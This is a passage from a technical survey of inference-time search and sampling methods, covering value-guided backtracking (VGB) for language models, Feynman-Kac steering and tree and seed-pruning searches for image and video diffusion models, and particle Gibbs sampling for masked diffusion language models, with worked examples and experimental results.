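In the second example, the base model writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies the text's tilt weight by 2.72. So 73% of the digits in the target are ones. The scorer is one step behind, giving each partial text the value of the same text without its last digit.

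This score is always off by less than a factor of two, but it is useless for choosing the next digit because 0 and 1 always get the same score. The step-by-step sampler therefore writes ones only half of the time, like the base model. But once the program has written another digit, the score depends on whether the previous one was a 0 or a 1. A program that could go back could use that information.

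### The VGB algorithm

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), is a random walk on the tree of partial texts. It starts at the empty text. At each step it stays where it is with probability 1/2, a rule that the proof needs but the experiments omit. Otherwise it either erases the last token or adds a new one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

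$$\text{erase } x_t:\ \hat V(x_{1:t}),\qquad \text{add } x_{t+1}:\ p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\,\hat V(x_{1:t+1}).$$

Here *p* is the base model and $\hat V$ is the estimated value. When the text is empty, the walk can only add a token, and when it is finished, the walk can only erase one.

In the first example with ε = 0.1, if a partial text ends in a and has a true value of 1 unit, the weight for erasing is 1.1, and the weights for adding a, b and c are 0.55, 0.50 and 0. When the walk moves, it erases the final a 51% of the time, compared with 49% for a final b. The scorer's error therefore makes the walk more likely to add an a, but also more likely to erase it.

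In the second example, the walk moves forward 59% of the time after a 1 and 35% after a 0, so the late score makes it erase zeros more often than ones.

VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 as a way to turn approximate counts into random samples. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a wider class of random processes that can rewind to earlier states. Some previous backtracking methods for language models relied on several hand-set parameters to decide when to go back and how often, whereas VGB uses the step scores to set the probability of going back.

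### Why intermediate errors cancel

Each partial text is linked to the text one token shorter. Give that link the weight

$$w(x_{1:t})=p(x_{1:t})\,\hat V(x_{1:t}),$$

where $p(x_{1:t})$ is the base model's probability of writing the whole partial text. The longer and the shorter text both use this same weight, apart from a constant at each text that drops out when the program turns weights into probabilities. The walk therefore chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to *w*, whether it is moving forward or back.

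In the long run, such a walk spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of the links that meet there. An unfinished text has several links, but a finished text *x* has only one, so its share of the time is proportional to

$$p(x)\,\hat V(x).$$

If the final score is the exact weight exp(r(x)/β), these shares form the tilted distribution. The scores of unfinished texts affect how quickly the walk reaches these shares and how much of its time it spends on finished texts, but not how it divides that time among them.

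Even if the scorer in the first example also overrates finished texts that end in "a", the effect is small. In the long run, the last letter is "a" 52.4% of the time, and every earlier letter is "a" exactly half the time.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The main guarantee assumes that the final reward is exact and that the score of every partial text is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. For texts of *H* tokens, VGB then needs a number of steps of the order of

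$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta),$$

ignoring further logarithmic factors. If the walk is at a finished text when it stops, the distribution of that text is within a total variation distance of δ of the target.

The square of *H* comes from the walk's frequent reversals. With exact scores, the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for erasing one, so the walk steps back half of the time and progresses slowly. Its chance of stopping at a finished text may also be as low as 1/(8(1 + ε)*H*). Repeating the run until it stops at one raises the total to the order of *H*³ steps, but making the walk stay longer at finished texts brings it back to *H*².

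This takes far less computation than accepting or rejecting whole outputs. In the first example at length 100, the base model avoids c about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, whereas *H*² is 10,000. SMC can also approach the target despite imperfect step scores, as described earlier. Golowich and colleagues point out that SMC's particles can run in parallel, so its running time grows only in proportion to *H*, while VGB has to take its steps one after another. They also show that a run of VGB can be matched to a run of a particle method, so the two approaches are more similar than they seem.

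A learned scorer is unlikely to be accurate on every partial text. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second result that only limits the average error. At each length, the average ratio of the score to the true value must be at most 1 + ε, and so must the average of the inverse ratio. Both averages are over partial texts from the target distribution. This result does not need an exact final reward, but it requires a number of steps of the order of *H*⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ and promises less. Texts that hold at least 1 − δ of the target's probability each appear with at least

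$$\frac{\delta}{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

of their target probability. For *H* = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, that fraction is about 1 in 58,000. The guarantee rules out exponentially bad coverage, but it does not make a single output trustworthy.

Ordinary training does not guarantee even this condition. Developers usually fit a scorer by minimising its squared error on the base model's own texts. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where this is not enough, because good partial texts can be so rare under the base model that large errors on them hardly affect the average error.

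Small absolute errors can be just as misleading. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is correct. Its first 20 digits have a true value of about one in a million. A scorer that gives zero to every partial string of up to 20 digits is almost perfectly accurate in absolute terms, but it provides no guidance for choosing those digits.

If the errors are small compared with the base model's overall success rate on the prompt, adding a constant about the size of the largest error to every score satisfies the average-error condition. It also prevents a mistaken score of zero, which would permanently stop the walk from entering that branch.

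### Experiments with matching brackets

Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of correctly matched brackets, 80% of them square. They then asked it to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets, a kind of opening it had rarely seen. It succeeded only 2.8% of the time.

The experiment used a scorer trained on 10,000 of the model's completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method. The methods had no way to check whether a finished string was correct, so the scorer also supplied the final score. Block best-of-N draws several candidates for the next few tokens and keeps the one with the highest score. Block rejection sampling picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its score.

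| Method | Average steps | Accuracy | Different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step sampler | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 candidates of 1 token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Block best-of-N, 32 candidates of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Block rejection sampling, 32 candidates of 8 tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

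None of the 50 settings of the two block methods beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. Block best-of-N could be slightly more accurate, but only by returning the same few answers.

VGB took 23 times as many steps as the step-by-step sampler. In these experiments, its walk ended at the first finished text, which saves time but can bias the distribution. With exact scores, it would have needed 17², or 289, steps on average. VGB also requires more scoring than the step counts show, because each of its steps compares all eight possible next symbols.

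A simple program can check whether brackets match, so this task can be solved with less computation than VGB uses by sampling several answers and keeping one that passes. Four independent tries with the step-by-step sampler would take 68 steps and produce at least one correct answer 97% of the time. VGB's gain in accuracy therefore matters most when no such check exists, or when outputs are so long that the step-by-step sampler almost never succeeds.

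Momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by a factor of five and raised accuracy. Jeon and Tao extend VGB to continuous data such as images. They prove that if the walk tends to keep its direction, the expected time to reach a finished sample grows only in proportion to the number of points where it can turn back. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts VGB to masked diffusion language models.

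A second experiment used 12 difficult openings and gave the methods an exact check of finished strings. Every answer was then correct, so the methods were compared on how closely the positions of the opening brackets followed the target distribution. VGB had a smaller error than the step-by-step sampler on all 12 openings, with an average of 0.25 against 0.39. The faster version of VGB, which uses momentum, had about the same error as the step-by-step sampler.

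Drawing whole strings from the base model until one passes the check gives exactly the right distribution. This took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. The saving is modest because the strings are short and the base model succeeds between 1% and 10% of the time on these openings. The saving should grow quickly with string length.

Backtracking was useful well before the end of a string. For one opening, the step-by-step sampler most often made its first mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 tokens. The average score fell soon afterwards, which would have prompted VGB to backtrack.

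### A scorer that learns some positions late

Delayed scores can also arise naturally in training. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task from blocks of four or five binary digits, in which the last digit of each block shows whether the number of ones before it is odd or even. An answer is correct only if that number is even in every block. The second-to-last digit therefore decides whether a block is correct, but to score the block at that point, the scorer has to work out whether the number of ones is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Once the last digit has been added, the scorer can read the answer from that digit.

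Partway through training, the scorer had learned the easy positions but not the hard ones. A forward-only sampler therefore had to guess in every block, so its chance of getting all eight blocks right was 1 in 256. VGB could erase each wrong guess as soon as the next digit revealed the error. It found correct answers in less wall-clock time than the forward-only sampler, and its advantage grew with the length of the text.

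### Experiments with Python tests and a forbidden letter

The results with a pretrained language model are weaker. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a test for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Both methods could check finished tests, so they returned only valid ones. Rohatgi and colleagues compared the distributions of these tests.

| Measure | Step-by-step sampler | VGB |
|---|---|---|
| Error in distribution of list lengths | 92.2 | 69.8 |
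| Error in distribution of item types | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Share of different tests | 37.0% | 37.4% |

Only the difference in list lengths is larger than the noise, at about two standard errors. In a related test of accuracy, VGB did better than the step-by-step sampler when the scorer used the model's internal representations of all the tokens written so far. The advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the last token's representation. Backtracking needs a scorer that can still detect an earlier mistake, and the last token's representation may mostly reflect recent text.

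The final task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", which the base model managed in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks every token that contains the letter and lets the model choose among the rest. This can leave the model with no good way to continue. In one output, it avoided the letter by misspelling a word as "hamburgars".

VGB needed no trained scorer here. It scored a partial text with *m* tokens still to write as $\alpha^m$ if the text contained no "e", and as zero otherwise. If the base model assigns total probability *q* to the permitted next tokens, the walk backtracks with probability α/(α + *q*). For α = 0.3, this is 25% when *q* is 0.9 and 86% when *q* is 0.05. The walk therefore tends to leave positions where the base model gives the permitted tokens little probability.

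Over a wide range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's texts as more coherent than those of the usual method, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability. Both measures are proxies for good writing, but a bias towards one judge would not explain why they agree.

### Errors in the final score

Of the scores VGB uses, only the final one affects its target, so VGB removes the effect of intermediate errors but keeps any error in the final score. If the final score is wrong, more steps bring the walk closer to the wrong target. In the earlier example with four outputs, VGB would return the overrated D as often as sampling from the tilted distribution would, however long it ran.

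Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such errors do not grow with length. If every final weight is within a factor *k* of the correct one, no finished text is more than *k*² times too likely or too unlikely in the long run. But *k* can be large, because overrating an output's reward by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.7 at beta = 1 and by 55 at beta = 0.25.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores a whole solution by multiplying its step scores. If backtracking used this product as the final score, errors in the step scores would enter the target, as with SMC, and backtracking would preserve the accumulated error instead of cancelling it.

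## Searching in image and video diffusion models

Two attempts at the same prompt differ only in their random noise, so searching for a better image means searching over noise. The resampling and tree methods used for text also work here if the program treats each noisy intermediate image as an unfinished output.

### Searching over the starting noise

The simplest search is best-of-N over starting noises, which Ma and colleagues studied in 2025 along with a local version called zero-order search. Zero-order search starts from one noise, tries several others close to it, moves to whichever scores best and repeats. Both methods offer a way to use more computation once extra denoising steps stop helping, usually after a few dozen.

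Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, point out that Ma and colleagues used only deterministic samplers, for which the starting noise is the only thing to search. The update rule of DDIM, a common sampler, shows why. In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, one step is

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t z_t,$$

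where $\hat x_0$ is the denoised estimate, $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $z_t$ is fresh random noise. If $\sigma_t$ is zero, the current image completely determines the next one. Copying a promising half-finished image then produces identical finished images, so resampling gains nothing.

If $\sigma_t$ is positive, the sampling path can branch at every step. Four candidate noises at each of 18 steps give 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, possible paths from a single starting noise.

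Fresh noise can also lower image quality. Flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally use deterministic samplers, and Guimarães and Perona (2026) found in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* that this model's built-in random mode gave worse results. To test resampling methods on it, they wrote a sampler with adjustable noise and used the highest noise level that did not reduce the reward.

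### Feynman–Kac steering

Feynman–Kac steering is sequential Monte Carlo with noisy images as the particles. At chosen steps, the program multiplies each particle's weight by a factor called a potential, $G_t$, and resamples. Singhal and colleagues allow any potentials whose product along a path equals the final tilt:

$$G_T\times G_{T-1}\times\dots\times G_0=\exp(r(x_0)/\beta).$$

As with text, the particles then approach the tilted distribution as their number grows, and the choice of potentials affects only how many particles the search needs. If every potential except the last is 1, the method reduces to weighting finished images.

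Write $r_t$ for the reward of the denoised estimate at step *t*. Singhal and colleagues tested three kinds of potential:

- The difference potential is $\exp((r_t-r_{t+1})/\beta)$, which rewards a rise in the score since the previous check.
- The max potential is $\exp(m_t/\beta)$, where $m_t$ is the particle's highest score so far.
- The sum potential is $\exp(s_t/\beta)$, where $s_t$ is the total of its scores so far.

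With difference potentials, the intermediate scores cancel along the path, leaving the final reward minus the first score. These potentials therefore meet the condition exactly only if the first potential includes the first score, or if all starting noises have the same score. For the other two kinds, the last potential has to divide out all the earlier ones.

Suppose β is 1 and particle A scores 1, 2 and 2 at three checks, while particle B scores 1, 1 and 1.5. The difference potential favours A by 2.7 to 1 at the second check and B by 1.6 to 1 at the third, because only B's score has risen since the second check. Overall, A leads by 1.6 to 1, the ratio their current scores justify. The max potential favours A at both checks, so A leads by 4.5 to 1 overall. The potential at the final step would remove the excess, but it cannot bring B back if resampling has already dropped it.

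Despite this, with four particles, the max potential had the highest average score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, for all four models tested. With Stable Diffusion v2.1, the averages were 0.616 for max, 0.578 for difference and 0.569 for sum. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the difference potential suffers because ImageReward, the preference model they used as the reward, has a maximum of 2, so a particle that reaches it early can gain nothing more. The max potential also left less variety among the particles. It is better suited to producing one good image than to sampling faithfully from the tilted distribution.

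The program does not need to resample at every step, since the image hardly changes from one step to the next. In the main image experiments, it resampled after every 20th step of 100. Resampling less often also lets copies of the same particle develop into different images.

A better intermediate reward can matter more than the choice of potential. In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues used four particles and a classifier's gradients to steer a model trained without class labels towards one of 1,000 object classes. When the classifier scored denoised estimates, the average probability of the requested class was 0.59 with the difference potential and 0.65 with the max potential. A classifier trained on noisy images raised it to 0.88 with either potential.

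### A small model against a fine-tuned larger one

The best-known result compares Stable Diffusion v2.1 (about 0.8 billion parameters) with SDXL (2.6 billion). GenEval prompts specify particular objects, numbers, colours and positions, and an object detector checks the images. The search used ImageReward as its reward and did not use HPS, a second preference model. The times are for one A100 GPU.

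| Model and method | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.1, one image | 0.510 | 0.372 | 0.253 | 4.6 |
| v2.1, best-of-4 | 0.617 | 0.888 | 0.263 | 15.6 |
| v2.1, steering with 3 particles | 0.599 | 0.864 | 0.265 | not reported |
| v2.1, steering with 4 particles | 0.629 | 1.006 | 0.268 | 17.4 |
| SDXL, one image | 0.557 | 0.871 | 0.289 | 11.5 |
| SDXL fine-tuned on preferences, one image | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.296 | 11.5 |
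| SDXL, best-of-4 | 0.635 | 1.236 | 0.296 | 42.3 |
| SDXL, steering with 4 particles | 0.649 | 1.298 | 0.302 | 43.5 |

With three particles, the small model matched prompts better than the fine-tuned large one. Best-of-4 with the small model beat the large one by a wider margin, so most of the gain comes from generating several samples and using a reward to choose among them. Adding resampling to best-of-4 raised the GenEval score by 0.012 on v2.1 and 0.014 on SDXL.

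The small model's speed advantage depends on the hardware. Singhal and colleagues report that steering it with four particles took 9.1 seconds on two GPUs, compared with 11.5 seconds for one SDXL image. On one GPU, steering took about 50% longer than SDXL. The fine-tuned SDXL also scored clearly higher on HPS, so the small model's advantage in following prompts does not extend to every measure of quality.

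Search can also improve a fine-tuned model. Steering the fine-tuned SDXL with four particles raised its GenEval score from 0.581 to 0.676, the highest in the study.

Another alternative, gradient guidance, uses the reward's gradient to push each noisy image towards a higher score. With Stable Diffusion v1.5, it took 20 seconds per image and raised the GenEval score from 0.44 to only 0.45, while steering took 8.1 seconds and reached 0.54. Combining the two gave 0.56 but took 55 seconds. Unlike steering, gradient guidance also needs a differentiable reward.

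All these steering results used a β of 0.1, a strong tilt that makes the particles similar. On v2.1, a measure of the variety among four images fell from 0.295 without steering to 0.106. With the difference potential and the same resampling schedule, increasing β to 0.5 raised variety to 0.221 and lowered the average GenEval score from 0.578 to 0.559. A designer who wants several varied options may prefer the weaker tilt.

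### SVDD and DSearch

SVDD (soft value-based decoding in diffusion models) is a greedier method from 2024. At each step, it draws *k* possible next states from the current one, scores their denoised estimates and continues from one of the states. It can pick that state at random, with higher-scoring states more likely to be chosen, or always take the best, which amounts to best-of-*k* at every step.

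SVDD and Feynman–Kac steering with *k* particles run the network about equally often but explore differently. Steering can keep images from several starting noises until late in the run. SVDD keeps only one starting noise at the first step, when the denoised estimate is still very blurry, so later choices can only vary the details of what that noise produces.

DSearch, from 2025, starts with several candidates and, according to Guimarães and Perona, reduces their number over time while drawing more continuations from each. For example, it might go from eight candidates with one continuation each to four with two, and then to two with four. The number of images in progress stays at eight, so memory use stays constant while DSearch samples more thoroughly from the remaining candidates.

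Both methods still act on the scores of denoised estimates and, like beam search, cannot return to a branch after dropping it.

### Diffusion Tree Sampling

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) avoids intermediate scores. The method finishes every image it starts and uses the final rewards to revise its estimates for the noisy states that led to each image. It stores those states in a tree so that it can use the results from earlier images when generating new ones.

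The estimate for a noisy state is a soft value, equal to β times the logarithm of the value function defined earlier. Each round follows the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Select: start at the root and move down, choosing among the stored branches with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\hat v/\beta)$, where $\hat v$ is a branch's soft value.
2. Expand: stop at a state that has fewer branches than its limit, and draw a new next state from the base model. The limit grows with the number of visits, so the tree branches most where the search goes most often.
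3. Roll out: denoise the new state to a finished image and add the whole path to the tree.
4. Back up: score the image, then update each state on the path, from the last to the first, by

$$\hat v(x_t)=\beta\log\Big(\text{average over branches of }\exp(\hat v(x_{t-1})/\beta)\Big).$$

The paper's derivation averages over the branches, but its printed algorithm sums them, which would favour a state merely for having more branches.

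Suppose β is 1 and two starting noises, A and B, have each led to one image, with rewards of 0.2 and 1.0. The next round goes through B with probability 2.72/(1.22 + 2.72), or 69%. If that round adds a second image under B with a reward of 2.0, the average for B becomes (2.72 + 7.39)/2 = 5.05, and the chance of choosing B rises to 81%. If the second image has a reward of 0 instead, the chance falls to 60%. A stays in the tree either way, so one low reward does not eliminate it.

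Jain and colleagues proved that the distribution of finished images approaches the tilted distribution as the number of rounds grows. They also checked the estimates on two-dimensional toy data, using the average over 1,000 rollouts as the correct value. Both the denoised estimate and a single rollout gave large errors, which generally grew with the amount of noise. The tree's estimates had less bias and variance.

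They then took models trained without labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and steered them towards chosen classes. The table compares the method with Feynman–Kac steering and with DAS, a particle method that also uses reward gradients and phases the reward in gradually. Each method could run the network up to a million times. Scores are Fréchet inception distances, which are lower when generated images more closely resemble real images of the class.

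| Task | Diffusion Tree Sampling | DAS | Feynman–Kac steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Even or odd digits | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.313 |

The tree method matched the best competitor's result with as little as a tenth of the network runs. Its lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, which Jain and colleagues attribute to the reward, because it came from a classifier that was only about 85% accurate. Feynman–Kac steering had a higher average reward than the tree method on single digits and CIFAR-10, but its images were less varied and less like the real ones.

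For users who want one good image, a variant called Diffusion Tree Search scores each branch by its soft value plus a bonus for rarely visited branches and always follows the highest-scoring one, much like the Monte Carlo tree search rule given earlier. On 200 difficult prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and ImageReward, it outperformed best-of-N and Feynman–Kac steering. Jain and colleagues report that it matched best-of-N with up to five times less computation across their text-to-image and text-completion tests.

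Steering scored highest on an attractiveness reward that ignored the prompt, but Jain and colleagues judged its images visibly over-optimised. They suggest that the tree variant resists this because a soft value averages over many endings, so a very high reward has little effect on it if the base model rarely reaches that reward. The difference could also come from the strength of the tilt, since the steering runs used a β of 0.1, while the paper's default for its own method is 1.

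The tree helps mainly when the compute budget is large. Some of the published images took 100,000 network runs per prompt, as many as it takes to generate 2,000 images at 50 steps each. The rounds depend on one another, so the method is harder to run in parallel than particle resampling, although the program can group calls for states at the same step. Drawing more images from a finished tree requires no further network runs, but the images start to repeat if the user draws many more than the tree contains.

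### Noise-trajectory search

Ramesh and Mardani search for good noise at every step instead of only at the start. Their method treats each step as a separate problem, ignoring its effect on later choices. At each step, it starts with one random noise sample and runs 20 rounds of search. In each round, it draws four candidates, each of which is either a fresh random sample, with probability 0.4, or a sample near the current best. It scores the denoised estimate each candidate leads to and keeps the best candidate for the next round.

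The table shows the average probability that a classifier gave to the requested class for 64-by-64-pixel images made in 18 steps.

| Method | Class probability | Network runs |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.38 | 18 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.55 | 72 |
| Beam search | 0.55 | 144 |
| Zero-order search at every step | 0.63 | 1,440 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.97 | 3,888 |
| Noise-trajectory search | 0.99 | 1,440 |

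The gain over zero-order search comes from the occasional fresh draws, since the two methods otherwise work in the same way. Ramesh and Mardani found that fresh draws did best throughout the early steps, while local changes mattered most in the middle of denoising, when the reward was most sensitive to small changes in the image. Using the full 20 rounds only at those middle steps cut the number of network runs by more than half and changed the rewards by at most 0.04.

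The comparison with best-of-4 is uneven because noise-trajectory search ran the network 20 times as often, which would have been enough for best-of-80. The study also reports the same number of network runs per method for Stable Diffusion v1.5 as for the smaller model, although Stable Diffusion used 50 steps instead of 18. By the paper's formulas, noise-trajectory search would have needed 4,000 runs at 50 steps, and Monte Carlo tree search 30,000.

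More candidates did not always help, since the noise that looks best at one step can lead to a worse image later. Repeated local moves can also reach noise that the base model would almost never sample. With large moves and a reward for brightness, the search sometimes produced plain white images.

### Progressive seed pruning

Guimarães and Perona return to the starting noise, or seed, and ask how to consider more seeds for the same amount of computation. Their method, progressive seed pruning, starts eight images, keeps the best four after a quarter of the steps and keeps the best two after half. The number of complete runs this amounts to is

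$$8\times\tfrac14+4\times\tfrac14+2\times\tfrac12=4.$$

The method therefore examines eight seeds for the denoising cost of best-of-4. It makes no copies, so it works with deterministic samplers.

The search depends on early scores being good enough to keep the best seed. With ImageReward, the first cut kept the seed that would have produced the best of eight finished images about 80% of the time, and the second kept the best of four about 90% of the time. When a cut removed the best seed, another good one usually remained. Each cut lowered the final reward by about 0.01 on average, except with the weakest model.

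The researchers compared the methods on the 553 GenEval prompts, giving each the denoising budget of four complete runs. For the main methods, they also had three raters judge whether each image matched its prompt, and took the majority view. The table gives the GenEval score and, where the researchers collected ratings, the share of images that most raters accepted.

| Method | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
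|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.434 / 0.431 | 0.529 / 0.531 | 0.713 / 0.787 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.542 / 0.594 | 0.629 / 0.682 | 0.747 / 0.831 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 0.531 / 0.569 | 0.627 / 0.676 | 0.742 / 0.837 |
| Steering, improved resampling | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.747 |
| SVDD | 0.489 | 0.556 | 0.719 |
| DSearch | 0.506 / 0.514 | 0.589 / 0.649 | 0.704 / 0.824 |
| Noise-trajectory search | 0.478 | 0.580 | 0.699 |
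| Progressive seed pruning | 0.574 / 0.624 | 0.645 / 0.713 | 0.747 / 0.841 |

Progressive seed pruning came first on both measures, apart from a three-way tie on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The human ratings support it less firmly than the ranking suggests, because its leads over best-of-4 were 3.0, 3.1 and 1.0 percentage points, each about one standard error or less with 553 images per method. Its consistent lead across all three models is better evidence than any single gap.

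Ordinary Feynman–Kac steering did slightly worse than best-of-4 on GenEval with all three models, whereas Singhal and colleagues had found it slightly better. The two studies used different numbers of steps and different samplers for best-of-4. Resampling's advantage over best-of-4 is evidently small enough for these differences to reverse it. The version with improved resampling did better by distributing copies more evenly and applying the reward more gently at first, much as systematic resampling and annealing do for text.

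SVDD, DSearch and noise-trajectory search, which choose among variations of a few starting noises, did worst, all scoring below best-of-4 with every model. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, SVDD and DSearch did reach higher ImageReward scores than best-of-4, so part of their gain in reward did not make images match the prompt better. Noise-trajectory search ran here with two rounds of two candidates per step, a far smaller budget than in its own paper.

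Guimarães and Perona attribute the pattern to when a diffusion model determines each feature of an image. The number and position of objects are coarse features that depend largely on the starting noise, so trying more seeds helps. Fine detail and aesthetic quality develop later, so trying more seeds has less of an advantage. On SDXL, DSearch scored 0.301 on HPS, which also reflects aesthetic quality, against 0.294 for progressive seed pruning.

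Progressive seed pruning takes slightly longer than best-of-4 because it decodes and scores intermediate images. On an H200 GPU, SDXL took 12.5 seconds with best-of-4, 13.7 with progressive seed pruning and 23.9 with best-of-8. Peak memory was 8.3 gigabytes with best-of-4, 10.8 with best-of-8 and 13.3 with progressive seed pruning. Guimarães and Perona attribute the higher memory use to SDXL's large decoder, which turns the model's compressed images into visible ones.

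The two cuts need little tuning, since the best of thousands of schedules improved little on the default. The sampler is deterministic, so the researchers could record the scores of complete runs once and replay them under each schedule without generating new images.

The same pruning works on any fixed list of starting points. In one test, every candidate had the same starting noise but a different rewording of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the GenEval score was 0.391 with one rewording, 0.512 with best-of-4, and 0.533 with pruning.

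### LatSearch for video

Early pruning matters more for video because each candidate takes far longer to denoise and decode. In LatSearch, Zhao and colleagues use the reward model described earlier, which scores the noisy compressed video without decoding it.

The search starts generating several videos and scores them at scheduled steps. At each check, it randomly selects which videos to continue, favoring those with higher scores. The random selection protects against relying too heavily on an imperfect reward model. The search also removes duplicates, because the deterministic sampler would turn them into identical videos. At the last check, it keeps only the video with the highest total score and finishes generating it.

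Denoising eight videos for the first fifth of the steps and then finishing only one would take 8 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.4 complete runs, 70% less denoising than best-of-8. Zhao and colleagues tested LatSearch with Wan2.1, an open video model, on VBench-2.0, which covers creativity, common sense, control, physics and the depiction of people. LatSearch improved on ordinary Wan2.1 output across these areas. Its quality was similar to or better than that of the strongest earlier search methods, and it took up to 79% less time.

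Choosing the final video by its total score lets a poor early score outweigh an excellent last one, even though the last score is usually more reliable. Multiplying step scores for text has the same drawback.

### Errors in the base model

The methods so far take the base model's distribution as given and tilt it by the reward. In scientific work, that distribution may itself be inaccurate. *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models* (Wen, Grenioux and colleagues, 2026) studies molecules, where a physical energy function determines how often each shape should occur. A diffusion model trained on examples reproduces those frequencies only approximately.

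Suppose a molecule should spend half its time in each of two shapes, but the model gives the first shape a probability of 0.6. A correct reward multiplies the weight of the second shape by 2.72. Its probability should then be 1.36/(0.5 + 1.36) = 73%, but tilting the model's distribution gives 1.09/(0.6 + 1.09) = 64%. The random error in this figure is about 5 percentage points with 100 independent samples and about half a point with 10,000. The 9-point bias remains even with a correct reward and any number of particles, because it comes from the model's probabilities.

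Wen and colleagues call this the endpoint mismatch. They also identify a path-tracking error, which affects methods that calculate particle weights from the model's learned gradients. The weight formulas assume that the learned distributions at successive noise levels are related exactly as the diffusion equations require. In an imperfect model they are not, so the weights are wrong even when the target is the model's own tilted distribution. Feynman–Kac steering with the base model's own steps avoids the path-tracking error because its weights depend only on the potentials.

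Their correction needs the true energy $E^*$ and a diffusion model that outputs an energy at each noise level instead of only a gradient. A low energy means a high probability. At stage *k* of the run, the particles follow a distribution proportional to $\exp(-\Phi_k)$, with

$$\Phi_k(x)=E_k(x)-r_k(x)+\kappa_k\left[E^*(x)-E_{\text{end}}(x)\right].$$

Here $E_k$ is the model's energy at that stage, $E_{\text{end}}$ is its energy for finished samples, and $r_k$ is a reward that the program phases in. The factor $\kappa_k$ rises from 0 to 1, so at the end the model's energy cancels and leaves $E^*-r$, the correct target. A second set of formulas gives weights that stay valid along this path even though the model is imperfect.

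In a test with six clusters of points in 64 dimensions and 2,048 particles, the standard method's particles ended in the wrong clusters. Correcting only the weights still led to the wrong target, while correcting only the target made the weights so uneven that all the surviving particles descended from a single one. With both corrections, the particles reached the intended distribution. The full method also closely matched the target distributions for two small peptides.

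Image generation has no equivalent of the energy function, and the usual aim is to tilt the model's own distribution. Wen and colleagues note that the endpoint mismatch therefore does not arise there. A flawed image model still limits the search, because even with a perfect reward, the search can seldom find a well-formed hand if the model almost never generates one.

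## Searching in masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with every token masked and fills in the text over several steps, in any order. Suppose one can write only two six-token sentences: "The dog barked at the cat", with probability 0.6, and "The cat hissed at the dog", with probability 0.4. One run of the network while all six tokens are masked gives separate probabilities for each position. "The", "at" and "the" are certain. The second token is "dog" with probability 0.6 or "cat" with probability 0.4, and the third and sixth tokens also have 0.6/0.4 splits.

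If the program unmasks the third token first and draws "hissed", the next run gives "cat" and "dog" with certainty in the other two positions. But if it draws all three uncertain tokens at once, it draws each independently. The result is one of the two real sentences only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and otherwise a mixture such as "The cat barked at the cat".

A search can fill in the remaining masks at any step and score this guess at the whole text, much as an image search scores the denoised estimate. The image estimate can be blurry, while the text guess is made of definite words that may not fit together. Two guesses from the same state can also get very different scores. The search can also mask a token again. To repair "The cat barked at the", it can mask "cat" and keep the rest, whereas a left-to-right search would have to erase everything from "cat" onwards. Standard samplers,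 however, keep every token they reveal.

### Particle Gibbs sampling

SMC works with partly masked texts as particles, but it makes only one pass from masks to finished texts. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, repeat the pass with particle Gibbs sampling, which Puri and colleagues had already applied to left-to-right models. The method carries one trajectory, meaning a finished text and all the partly masked states that led to it, from each pass to the next:

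1. Generate one text with the base model and keep its trajectory as the reference.
2. Run SMC with *k* particles, one of which retraces the reference. Resampling can copy this particle but cannot drop it.
3. Choose one of the *k* finished trajectories at random, favouring high rewards, as the new reference. Return to step 2.

A good text therefore stays in the population for the next pass even if its early scores are low, and other particles can copy it partway and finish it differently. If the scores of partial texts are exact, the method approaches the tilted distribution as the number of iterations grows, even with only two particles. However, the algorithm as printed counts the final reward twice, once in the step-by-step weights and again when it chooses the new reference. Counting the reward twice has the same effect as halving beta.

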